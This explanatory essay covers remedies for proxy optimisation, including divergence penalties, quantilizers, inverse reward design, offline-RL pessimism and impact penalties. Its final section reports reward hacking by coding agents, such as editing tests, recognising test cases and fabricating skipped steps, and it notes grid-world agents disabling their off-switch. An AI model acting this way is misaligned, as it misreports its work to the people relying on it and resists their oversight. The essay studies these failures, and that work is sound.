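KL divergence measures changes in an action's probability on a logarithmic scale, so it adds only a small penalty when a very rare action becomes enormously more likely. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed reward errors depends on this.

Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the original model. A policy can copy that model almost all the time but produce one of these overrated outputs with probability 1/√t. This adds at least √t to the policy's average proxy reward.

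| Error size t | Share of overrated outputs | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0027 |

The reward rises without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no fixed penalty on the divergence can stop the reward from rising. If usefulness is measured from 0 to 1, the average usefulness of the policy in the middle row can differ from the original model's by at most 0.001. With normally distributed rewards, by contrast, a divergence of 0.020 allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

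Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, so this is mainly a warning about future reward signals. The argument also shows only that such policies exist. Training might never find outputs that the original model produces once in a trillion attempts, but the penalty would do almost nothing to discourage them.

A quantilizer doesn't have this weakness. The policy in the middle row makes the overrated outputs a billion times more likely, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer can't make any output more than 100 times more likely.

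Replacing the reward with its rank has a similar effect. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores each response by the share of the original model's responses that it beats, so no score can exceed 1. Training raises the probability of only the top 23% of responses when β = 0.1, and only the top 5% when β = 0.01. With these ranks in the exponential formula, no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the original model. The cost guarantee of a quantilizer with q = β therefore applies, at least to the ideal policy that training aims for.

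### A different measure of distance

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed another penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), where they also defined reward hacking. Under their definition, a score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

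If the managers' speeds are spread evenly from 2 to 6, the correlation between the planner's score and true value is 0.89. Running the vehicles at 10 lowers true value from 22.7 to 0, so it counts as reward hacking. If the reference policy instead covers all speeds from 0 to 10 evenly, the correlation is zero, so the score is not a proxy by this definition.

Their penalty uses the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy. Because it squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm, it is very large for the policies in the heavy-tail example, at about 10,000, 1 million and 100 million for the three rows of that table.

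The correlation r then gives a guarantee. One can split true value into a part that follows the score and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Moving a distance of χ² from the reference policy can't lower the remainder's average by more than its standard deviation times √χ². If every quantity is measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

gain in true value ≥ r × gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)

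For the 0.2-quantilizer with the managers' base, χ² is 4, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.8 in the warehouse's units. The actual gain is 1.9. Taylor's guarantee is much weaker here, only that true value won't fall below −31. But the firm needs to know the correlation to use the stronger guarantee, which means measuring wear and injuries at the managers' usual speeds.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just which actions they choose. This matters because a small change in steering at every step can take a vehicle somewhere the reference policy never goes. In their experiments, which included simulated traffic control and language-model training, a penalty based on this comparison generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty.

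### The Goldilocks result

The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns highly capable planners that maximise an underspecified objective. The paper also proves that a weaker planner can benefit from very little information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, applies to a planner that starts from the best policies available without knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences, and optimises with a penalty on KL divergence. Some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation will improve on the starting policies, however few bits of information the designer can supply. The only condition is that those policies sometimes differ in true value.

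The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus independent noise. As the planner begins to optimise, true value rises at a rate equal to that fraction times the variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation increases true value.

For proxies in general, the initial rate of change in true value is the covariance between the score and true value under the base distribution. The first small step therefore helps when the two are positively correlated under that distribution, which is the condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy. If the managers already ran the vehicles at speeds spread evenly from 4 to 8, the correlation would be negative and even slight optimisation would do harm. According to Wahi, other work on best-of-n has found cases where true value rises steadily, rises then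 falls, falls immediately, or falls then rises.

Goldilocks' law shows that a useful setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't identify the setting or guarantee a large gain. In the warehouse with normally distributed speeds, the best penalty raises true value by only 1. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting a planner's capability also limits what it can achieve.

### Finding the point at which to stop

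Developers can also limit optimisation by ending training or search early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in their experiments. The penalty changed how far the policy moved, but not the gold reward it achieved at a given distance. In Tian and colleagues' robot tests, stopping the Wall search after about ten iterations avoided the later decline.

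Someone has to measure true value to know when to stop optimising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for tuning best-of-n and its variants to avoid the decline in true value. One variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random rather than fixed number of candidates. The paper reports significantly better results than standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

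Noise makes the peak hard to locate. Suppose the warehouse raises its speed one unit at a time and measures true value each month with a random error whose standard deviation is 3. Between speeds of 5 and 6, true value falls by only 1, and the firm would need about 72 months of data at each speed for that difference to reach two standard errors. Between 8 and 9 it falls by 7, which one or two months at each speed would usually reveal. The firm is therefore likely to stop slightly late, which does little damage when the harm grows gradually. Stopping late could be disastrous if a part breaks suddenly above some speed, or if the injuries appear only years later.

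### Planners that aim for a target

Quantilizers and KL penalties still favour higher scores. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts on AI safety, argues against maximising an objective function at all. An aspiration-based planner is instead given a target, such as a range for the expected amount of some quantity, and looks for a way to meet it.

A planner given a target of 50 for modelled value could meet it by running the vehicles steadily at 5, the warehouse's best speed. But it could also meet the target on average by parking them on half the days and running them at 10 on the others, which would have a true value of 0. The designers of such planners therefore want explicit safety criteria for choosing among the plans that meet the target. Those criteria also need care, since a penalty on variation led the planner to buy 20 spare vehicles. If people are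 likely to interfere, stopping them may be the surest way to reach even a moderate target.

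## Can an AI planner be made to allow for what its objective omits?

A quantilizer or a divergence penalty leaves the warehouse planner's score at 10x for a speed x, so the score still omits the damage of x² from wear and injuries. A designer could instead correct the score, as the manager did by estimating the damage. That estimate produced a moderate speed only when it rose more and more steeply at higher speeds. An automatic correction likewise has to grow as the search moves towards extreme settings, and by enough to outweigh the gain in score.

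### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a planner should treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of those situations.

Suppose the warehouse's motors could reach a speed of only 4 when the designer wrote the score 10x. The planner ran the vehicles at 4, and the designer was satisfied. But a score of 10x − kx² peaks at a speed of 5/k, so it would also have led to a speed of 4 for any k up to 1.25. The choice of 10x therefore shows only that k is probably no higher than 1.25, not that damage is zero. If the firm then installs motors that can reach 10, the planner has reason to doubt its score at speeds above 4.

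In the general method, φ lists the features of an outcome, such as how many squares of grass a robot crosses. The true reward is a sum of these features with unknown weights w. The designer picks proxy weights, and the method assumes that a proxy is more likely the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of true weights as

P(w given the proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

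Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy, and φ̃ lists the average feature values that result from following the proxy in the training environment. A higher β means more trust in the designer's skill. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have chosen, which stops the method from favouring weights that make every outcome look good. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

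*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates for the true reward can include rewards the designer could not have written. The planner can therefore consider penalties that the designer had no way to specify, provided someone includes them among the candidates.

### A robot that meets lava for the first time

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so the proxy didn't include it. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered it.

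In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. No lava appeared in training, so any weight on lava fitted the designer's choice equally well. In a harder version, the robot received a list of 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava. A robot using inverse reward design and cautious planning entered lava less often than one that optimised the proxy as written.

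The method also reduced a form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but in the test one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target where the two readings still matched. All the robots did much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava as a target.

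### Why uncertainty needs risk aversion

Uncertainty about the reward wasn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves 2 units of reward, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be 10 or −10. The average weight is 0, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A planner that maximises worst-case reward counts the lava as −10 and goes around.

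Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled candidate weights and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. Choosing the worst candidate separately at each step worked much better than using one worst candidate for the whole route. The researchers suspect that few candidates in a limited sample assign a low value to every hazard.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for reward. If the designer's units happen to give one action zero reward under every candidate reward function, the planner will pick that action unless another has a positive reward under all of them. Using the average features from training as the reference point worked best in Lavaland, though the best choice probably depends on the task.

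In the warehouse with new motors, suppose every k from 0 to 1.25 is equally likely. Planning for the average k, 0.625, gives a speed of 8 and a true value of 16. Planning for the worst case, 1.25, gives a speed of 4 and a true value of 24. Risk aversion helps here because the true k, 1, is near the top of the range.

It does less well if the range is 0.5 to 2. The worst case then gives a speed of 2.5, while the mean of 1.25 gives 4. The table shows what these speeds and the original planner's 10 would be worth for different values of k.

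| Actual k | Speed 2.5 (worst case) | Speed 4 (mean) | Speed 10 (no correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.9 | 32 | 50 |
| 1 | 18.75 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8 | −100 |

With the true k of 1, the cautious planner achieves a true value 5.25 lower than the planner that uses the mean. It does better only if k is above about 1.54. Its speed depends entirely on the highest k that people choose to include in the range. If they extended the range to 20, the planner would choose a speed of 0.25 and achieve a true value of 2.4.

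Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a planner of this kind avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, raise a different objection, that the method relies on the proxy being correct in the training environment. If the designer had tested the planner at speeds up to 10 and still written 10x, the inferred k would be 0.5 or less, so even the worst case would allow a speed of 10.

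The method also can't represent uncertainty about the value of something that its data don't reflect. Lava had no label in the harder version of Lavaland, but it looked different from dirt and grass. Hearing damage from the vehicles' horns may leave no trace in the planner's data, in which case no candidate reward will penalise it.

### Penalising what the world model does not know

A planner can also be pessimistic about its predictions. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the planner has to learn from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for taking action a in state s:

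penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the world model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the uncertainty estimate u is never smaller than the model's error and the penalty weight λ is large enough, a policy's penalised total never exceeds its true total and falls short of it by at most 2λ times the policy's total uncertainty. The factor is 2 because the model's estimate may be too low even before the penalty lowers it further. The planner's choice can therefore be worse than another policy by at most that other policy's shortfall. The choice should do about as well as the policy that produced the records, since the model is fairly accurate for that policy.

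In the warehouse, a world model trained on speeds up to 4 predicted damage of 4x at speed x, so the modelled value was 6x and the planner chose a speed of 10. A penalty of 10 for each unit of speed above 4 would be at least as large as the model's overestimate at every speed up to 10, and it would keep the planner at 4, where the true value is 24. With a penalty of 5 per unit, each extra unit of speed would still raise the score by 1, so the planner would choose 10 again.

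Nobody has a guaranteed limit on the error of a real neural network. The λ prescribed by the theory can also be very large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99, so a model error of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tuned λ by hand. They trained several networks and used the largest standard deviation that any of them predicted as the error estimate u, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee.

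Many methods of this type measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, explains that this is meant to capture uncertainty due to a lack of data rather than randomness in the environment. But the networks can all make the same error. If every network fits the same straight line to the warehouse records, they will all underestimate the damage at a speed of 10, and there will be no disagreement to penalise.

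Despite this weakness, the penalty worked well in several simulations. In two of them, Yu and colleagues trained the planner on records of simulated animals learning to run forward, then gave it a different task. The table compares MOPO's average returns with those of MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no penalty.

| New task | Best return in the records | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
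|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumps as it runs | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant runs at a 30-degree angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a one-legged robot dataset that included expert behaviour. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the planner scored 24 there with the penalty and 56 without it, while a program that copied the recorded actions scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise finds that MOPO often fails to reach expert level when the data contain expert examples, although in theory it should only improve on the policy that produced the data.

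### Stopping at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (2020) uses a boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It classifies each pair of state and action as known or unknown, and any plan that reaches an unknown pair moves to a permanent state called HALT, with a large negative reward. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair counts as unknown when the predictions of several models differ by more than a threshold.

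A boundary at a speed of 4 would stop the warehouse planner from going faster, however large the predicted gain. But it would also stop the planner from taking one uncertain step to reach familiar conditions. A gradual penalty allows such a step if the gain is large enough.

Newer methods use both approaches. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated plan when it enters an uncertain region, after which the plan earns no more reward. This discourages the planner from entering such regions only if the predicted reward for continuing is positive. If every further step had a negative reward, ending the plan early would raise its score.

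This kind of pessimism does not help when the model predicts a consequence well but the objective omits it. If the warehouse's world model predicted every injury perfectly, the penalty would be zero at every speed, and a planner scored only on deliveries would still choose a speed of 10.

### Penalising change

An impact penalty discourages the planner from changing the world more than its task requires. Suppose the warehouse vehicles have been running at a speed of 2, and the designer subtracts w times the squared change from that speed. The score becomes

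10x − w(x − 2)²

which is highest at x = 2 + 5/w, or at 10 if the formula gives a higher speed.

| Weight w | Chosen speed | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 21 |
| 1.67 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 17.4 |

This correction does grow as the planner moves further from past settings, and it can be applied without knowing what causes damage. The advantage is clearest with the horns, which add only 0.1 to the score per unit of loudness. When the manager overlooked them, the planner turned them up to 10, for a true value of −74. If the horns have been at 0.1 in the past, and the squared change from that level is penalised with a weight of 1, the planner raises them only to 0.15. With the same weight on changes in speed, the total true value is about 21, even though nobody realised that loud horns damage hearing.

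The right weight is hard to find because the score doesn't show that a weight of 1.67 is better than one of 0.5. A penalty on change also preserves existing harm. If the vehicles had been running at 8, the planner would choose 8 + 5/w, which is faster than 8 whatever the weight w, even though slowing down would be better.

### Measuring lost options

Squared distance treats all changes of the same size alike, although moving a vase and breaking it are very different. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many options the planner has removed. They define the reachability of state s from a given state as γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If N varies at random, they take the average. Their penalty, called relative reachability, is the average over all states s of

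max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the planner had done nothing.

For example, suppose there are ten states, γ is 1, and all ten are reachable from the baseline. The penalty is 0.6 if a robot pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only four states, and 0.2 if it pushes the box to the side and can still reach eight. A simpler measure, based only on whether the baseline is still reachable, may give the maximum penalty in both cases. In a test of this kind, the robot pushed the box into the corner under the simpler measure, but took the slightly longer and safer route under relative reachability.

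Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the planner's ability to achieve other objectives. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that it could achieve on objective i after taking action a in state s. The penalised reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

where "nothing" means taking no action. Suppose there are two other objectives, on which the planner could achieve 10 and 6 if it did nothing, but 7 and 7 after some action. The changes are 3 and 1, out of a total of 16, so the penalty is 0.25λ.

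The other objectives don't have to resemble what people want. Breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, including ones nobody has mentioned. In one of the test environments, five randomly generated objectives were enough to prevent a side effect. The robot still caused side effects if λ was too low, and it never finished its task if λ was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, which reduced the robot's ability to achieve any other objective to zero. This incurred a penalty of λ, which was then larger than the reward of 1.

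This method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that is about to be switched off could increase its future ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a related test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using discounted versions of either measure disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered every change. But penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

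### What counts as no change

The choice of baseline can itself give the planner bad incentives, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with three small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the robot walks to a goal. In another, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The third is the box test. The table gives results for discounted relative reachability with a penalty for losses only.

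| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi away from the customer | Saves the vase | Takes the safe route |
| Doing nothing from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Takes the safe route |
| Doing nothing at the latest step | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Takes the safe route |

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop the customer eating, because eating is irreversible. If the penalty instead measures difference from a world in which the robot never acted, where the vase ends up broken, the robot reduces its penalty by breaking the vase after collecting the reward. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems.

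Such a comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the planner has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and one of the other objectives is to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the planner does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249. Disabling the switch now changes the total by only 1, so the penalty is very small. The simplest version of the method that Turner and colleagues tested failed for this reason.

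The remedy is to use a world model to simulate what would follow if the planner did nothing for several more steps. Even then, inaction may be a poor standard of comparison. If a car on a winding road would crash if its controller did nothing, the controller is not penalised for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too.

Exact relative reachability is also impractical beyond small grid worlds, because it compares all pairs of states. Attainable utility preservation is easier to adapt. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts the weight λ as the system runs. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates, and gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes from a finite amount of data. This makes the weight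 easier to set, but only for outcomes that someone has classed as undesirable.

Impact penalties cover effects nobody has listed, but only if those effects change the planner's description of the world. If that description records where the vehicles are but not how loud they are, none of the random objectives will depend on noise either. The warehouse penalty avoided this problem because it applied directly to the loudness setting. A designer can penalise changes to any control variable in the same way, but this also discourages harmless changes.

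### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a perfect impact limit in their model, where attributes compete for resources and maximising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. They suppose that the planner can keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. If the proxy measures true utility with those attributes fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (their Proposition 2).

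In the earlier example with four attributes and exponential costs, suppose all four start at −0.5, for a utility of −2, and the proxy includes two of them. Maximising the proxy lowered utility to −8.62 when the omitted pair could fall to −5. If the planner must leave that pair at −0.5, the other two rise to 0.33 and utility rises to −0.34. The highest possible utility is 0, so the planner still achieves most of the possible gain.

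The guarantee is less useful when the planner can't change what it is rewarded for without changing the omitted attribute. In the warehouse, the planner can keep damage at the level for speed 2 only by staying at speed 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to make a planner avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The impact penalties described above are attempts to do this approximately.

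### Updating the objective as the planner works

People can also watch what the planner does and change its objective, but in the worst case this achieves nothing. A planner might raise advertising revenue slightly while destroying an enormous amount of community well-being, and this would still count as progress on the proxy. Under Proposition 3, switching the planner off immediately is the only safe choice for a principal who wants a guarantee against any such planner.

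Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the planner is efficient, meaning that it never chooses a state if another feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy, changes at least one attribute less, and changes none more. An efficient planner can still take resources from well-being, but only to spend them on something the proxy includes.

Under Theorem 3, the principal should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, or utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, any efficient gain in the proxy also raises true utility, because each unit of resources moves to where it is worth more. The result holds only nearby because sensitivities change as resources move. Over a small enough step, the gain is roughly proportional to the distance moved, while the error from changing sensitivities grows with the square of that distance.

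Suppose two of the four attributes have been neglected and are at −1, while the other two are at 0.49, for a utility of −1.02. A unit of resources yields 2.72 in the neglected pair and 0.61 in the other. The principal puts the neglected pair into the proxy, and utility rises until all four attributes reach 0. If nobody changes the proxy at that point and −1 is the lower limit, the planner continues until the pairs have swapped values and utility is back to −1.02.

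Proposition 4 therefore limits how far the planner can move between the principal's checks. If the planner can't leave the region where the proxy is reliable before the next check, every period brings an improvement. If the warehouse firm checks after every one-unit increase in speed, it can stop the planner soon after the best speed, but a planner that can jump from 4 to 10 between checks will leave the firm 24 worse off before anyone notices.

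Proposition 5 combines updating with fixed attributes. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the planner holds the rest constant. This converges to the best possible state. In the example, the planner first trades between one attribute at −1 and one at 0.49, which brings both to 0. It then does the same with the other two, and utility reaches its maximum of 0 after two updates.

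These results also require true utility to have diminishing returns and costs to rise suitably, but the practical assumptions are harder to meet. The principal has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including ones like well-being that were left out because they were hard to measure. The planner also must not hinder the updates, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress.

Efficiency is doubtful too, since many side effects free no resources. Warehouse noise, for example, harms the neighbours without making more deliveries possible. And an attribute nobody has thought of will never enter the ranking of sensitivities, however often the principal updates the proxy.

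### Correcting a world model with human judgements

People can correct a planner's predictions as well as its objective. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) argue that pessimism keeps planners away from uncertain regions they might usefully explore, and that collecting more data there can be expensive or dangerous. They propose instead showing people pairs of short sequences and asking which is more physically realistic.

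People's feedback on a world model's predictions depends on the question they are asked. Suppose the model wrongly lets a robot pass through a wall and reach its goal in three steps instead of seven. Someone asked which sequence does the task better may prefer the shortcut and so reinforce the error, while someone asked which is more realistic will reject it.

The method trains the model with a standard formula for comparisons. If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to sequence A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

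1/(1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Suppose the model gives the realistic route a log-probability of −3 and the route through the wall −1. The formula predicts that a person will prefer the realistic route only 12% of the time. When the person prefers it, training raises the model's probability for that route and lowers it for the other.

Each comparison carries little information. A simple world model trained from scratch needed around a million comparisons to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and focuses on situations where several versions of it disagree. The table shows the share of maze transitions predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

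| Maze size | Before | Comparisons from random situations | Comparisons from uncertain situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random situations made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random selection can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

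This evidence is preliminary. A program that knew the true rules made all the comparisons, so the tests don't show how well the method copes with human mistakes. The main results also measure prediction error and disagreement, not whether a planner using the repaired model chooses better plans. That is worth testing, because a search may exploit even a few remaining errors.

RENEW concentrates human comparisons where the models disagree, so it may collect few about a mistake that all the models share. The experiments also compared single steps, which suits obvious errors such as walking through walls. A person comparing two single steps in the warehouse could spot a vehicle passing through a shelf, but could not spot hearing loss that takes years to develop.

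## Do today's AI agents show the problem, and do the remedies help?

Most of the AI planners tested so far controlled simulated robots. A language-model agent is a language model that plans in text and is connected to tools such as a command line or an email account. It reads a task, writes a command, reads the result, and continues until it submits its work. Many of these agents write programs, which developers often score by running automated tests. The number of tests passed is a proxy objective, because the principal wants software that works and the tests only partly check whether it does.

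For example, suppose the warehouse firm asks an agent to repair the program that counts its deliveries, and ten tests check the repair. The agent could fix the fault, or it could write a program that recognises the ten test cases and returns the expected answers. Both programs pass every test, but the second will miscount tomorrow's deliveries.

### Where the optimisation happens

Developers can train an agent to score highly, or sample many of its attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. The agent can also search for a high score while it works on a task.

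Training has the clearest measured effect. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and inventing a summary for it earns full marks.

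They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, it rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding settings, which most resemble the training tasks. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to exploit it.

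*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two models from DeepSeek. The one trained mainly on examples exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. These rates correspond to 1 and 25 of the 180 tasks each model attempted, if every task in a chain counts separately. The two models began from the same pretraining but differ in everything that followed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

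Longer reasoning has a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited the score more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation.

Giving agents repeated attempts with feedback can also increase cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) let coding agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

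Best-of-n sampling could have a larger effect, because it discards honest attempts that fail. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of its attempts at a task it cannot solve honestly. If the developer samples ten independent attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a dishonest one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Extreme settings and loopholes

The warehouse planner scored well by pushing an ordinary quantity, speed, too far. An agent that returns memorised test answers exploits a loophole in the scorer, and it can do this without pushing any quantity to an extreme.

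Language models do sometimes increase an ordinary quantity too much. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and this reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then used those models' answers to train further models.

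Most of the benchmark evidence concerns loopholes. Thaman's categories include reading answers left in a neighbouring file, altering the scoring program, and fabricating the results of a skipped step. A loophole resembles the spike in Cross and colleagues' catastrophe theorems, where a proxy gives one bad option the highest score. The benchmarks therefore support the general claim that optimisation finds options the proxy overrates, but they provide much less evidence about Russell's claim that omitted variables go to extreme values.

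The difference affects which remedies can work. A penalty that grows with speed slows the warehouse vehicles, but copying the answers may not involve a large amount of anything that a similar penalty could target. A quantilizer also offers little protection when the loophole is already common in its base distribution.

### How cheating changes METR's time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. It gives the agent software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

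In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacking, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 runs as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, a modest change given the uncertainty of the estimate.

The choice mattered far more when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using disallowed strategies to improve the result. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

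| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the five cheating attempts are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of the five tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out discards data, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it removed every result on several of the most informative long tasks.

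METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong and colleagues avoided having to decide what counts as cheating by taking tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the one-off version, they changed a test's expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a second that required a different answer. They told the agents to follow the written instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

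LiveCodeBench supplied 103 short programming problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 repairs to real, multi-file software. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models also wrote programs that recognised a particular test, or that gave a different answer the second time a test supplied the same input.

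These rates show what agents do when an honest attempt is certain to score low, which is unusual. The tasks in Thaman's benchmark can be solved honestly, and the 13 models tested exploited the scoring in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that agents exploit scoring less when an honest solution is available.

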